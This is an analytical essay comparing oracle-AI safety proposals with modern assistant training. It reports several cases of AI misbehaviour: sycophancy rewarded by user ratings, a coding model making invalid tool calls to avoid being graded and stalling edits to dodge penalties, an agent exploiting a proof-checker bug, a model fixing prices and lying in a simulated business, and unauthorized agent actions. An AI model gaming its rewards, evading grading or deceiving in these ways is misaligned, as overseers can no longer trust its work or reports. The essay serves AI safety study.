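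A small added signal can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose the main signal gives 1 point more for correcting a user's mistake than for agreeing with it, while users' ratings give 3 points more for agreeing. If the ratings have weight *w*, correction leads by

(1 − *w*) × 1 − *w* × 3 = 1 − 4*w*,

so training favours agreement once the ratings make up more than a quarter of the total.

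OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Choosing a version this way breaks Bengio and colleagues' rule against selecting a predictor by the effects of its answers, regardless of how the developer trained it.

In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But it also makes the reward depend on more of an answer's later effects, whereas oracle designers try to fix the reward before those effects can influence it. In Oberman's model, the adviser gains from making people dependent only because its reward covers later rounds.

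### Feedback within hours

Users' reactions can now change a model on the same day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a programming software company, updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor converts users' reactions to one version into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. It can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

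Composer also learned to avoid being graded. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are formatted requests to other programs. Cursor originally discarded cases with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A counterfactual oracle that could influence the random draw might have a similar incentive to avoid being graded.

At one point Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

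Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because users notice when they don't get what they want. This is plausible for code, which visibly works or fails, but less so for advice, because a misled user may still be satisfied with the answer.

### Automatic checks fall between the two

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as repairing code until it passes a set of tests. The reward doesn't depend on a reader's opinion, so this training doesn't favour flattery or persuasion. But unlike in pretraining, the model's output determines the result that the program measures. If a task takes many steps, training also favours choosing each action for its effects, at least inside the test environment.

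A model can earn the same reward by exploiting a faulty check as by solving the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The procedure for a mathematical oracle should block this exploit, because a separate computer compares the proved theorem with the statement people wrote.

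### Memory and forbidden topics

An assistant's parameters don't change during a conversation, so a new chat can start from the same state as the last one did, much as an oracle does after a reset. Saving information about the user between chats weakens this protection. OpenAI found that such memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

Training can also limit which questions a model answers, and these limits sometimes apply outside chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, it always changed the subject. But a model that refuses dangerous topics can still answer open requests for plans and make forecasts that can change their own outcomes, both of which the oracle designers considered unsafe.

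### Predictor, character or agent

Researchers disagree about what kind of system this training produces. One view is that a language model is a predictor that can portray many characters and has no goals of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls this the simulators view and notes that it treats the characters as short-lived. Marks and colleagues compare the model under this view to the laws of physics, which govern people's behaviour without using people for any purpose. They credit earlier versions of the idea to several writers, including Andreas and janus in 2022.

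Some evidence for this view comes from how trained assistants behave outside their usual setting. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, and wrote no poem. If the system had a strong goal of its own, one might expect signs of it there too.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give later training a larger role. They think it selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the system behaves. This would account for a surprising result from 2025, in which models trained to write insecure code began expressing a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly puts flaws in another person's code is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. When the training prompts explicitly asked for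 insecure code, the models did not become malicious more generally.

Measurements of models' internal activity suggest that the Assistant is the default character but can give way to others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines a direction in this activity that corresponds to being an assistant. When asked to play an engineer, Llama 3.3 70B still acknowledged being a language model, but it denied being one when the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the direction exists before later training, and emotional conversations can move a model along it.

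Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent. Its actions are pieces of text, so it has less control and lower bandwidth than an agent that can act in other ways. Each answer has lasting effects on the world, which can shape the next question. They argue that the model would therefore have the same incentives to control events and manipulate users as any oracle that seeks only accuracy.

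This argument applies only if the system's objective covers its effects on later events and questions. Training on live users' reactions can reward such effects, but pretraining doesn't. There is also evidence that assistants pursue assigned goals. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues could attribute this behavior to the Assistant character, so the result supports calling the system an agent but doesn't show that the system has goals beyond the character's.

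An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears more directly on whether preferences can affect predictions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads means calculating a dice probability, which the model prefers, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The pretrained version usually gave each a probability of about one half.

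If these figures are treated as a forecast, the model put the chance of heads at 88/(88 + 1), or about 99 percent. For a fair coin, its expected squared error is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² ≈ 0.49,

compared with 0.25 for an honest 50 percent. Later training therefore made the forecast worse by shifting it towards the outcome that the Assistant prefers. The experiment doesn't show that the model was trying to influence anything, and Marks and colleagues think their observations do little to settle which description is right. For an oracle's designer, the shift is still a warning, because an honest predictor's preferences should have no effect on its forecasts.

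A system might also pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged. Training could then produce a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds each user's attention. An honest Assistant would not be enough to make such a system safe, because the mechanism could replace it with another character.

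Marks and colleagues accept that their account may become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone has produced superhuman chess and Go players, which had no human examples and therefore no character to copy. Developers greatly expanded later training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account had become worse at predicting assistants' behaviour.

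### From chat to agents

Asking people for feedback is slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to let systems work for longer without it. Genewein and colleagues expect this to favour autonomous agents even if a superintelligent system could work as an oracle. They cite two 2026 projects in which AI did far more than answer questions. In one, AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in less than two weeks. In the other, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes.

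An oracle could have proposed the same changes and left people to make them. But if a programmer reviewed 200 lines an hour, reading the translation of Bun would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Cursor expects users to leave agents working in the background and return only every few hours. That makes each episode longer and gives an agent more opportunities to affect its own reward.

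In 2026, developers also disclosed several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions. In one of these, the Hugging Face breach, METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Which expectations held

The oracle literature was right to doubt that people would accept tight restrictions. In 2014, Grace questioned whether closely supervised systems could always compete with more autonomous ones. People now read assistants' long answers freely, even though AI has out-persuaded expert debaters in experiments. Developers have also connected assistants to search engines, files and programs to make the assistants more useful. They did this without being persuaded by the AI, whereas the AI in the box-escape games had to talk a reluctant gatekeeper into releasing it.

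Getting AI systems to use human concepts has been less trouble than expected. Armstrong's slides *AI safety* list the need to "code all human moral concepts" among the flaws of proposed solutions. Today's assistants, when asked who won an election, would normally give a name rather than the list of atoms that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about in 2012. Nobody had to write rules for this, because the models learned from human text how people use words and what kind of answer they expect. Marks and colleagues even say that human concepts appear to be the assistants' "native language".

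However, a model can understand a request and still answer it badly. The GPT-4o update failed because training had rewarded the model for giving answers that users liked at the time, not because it misunderstood their requests.
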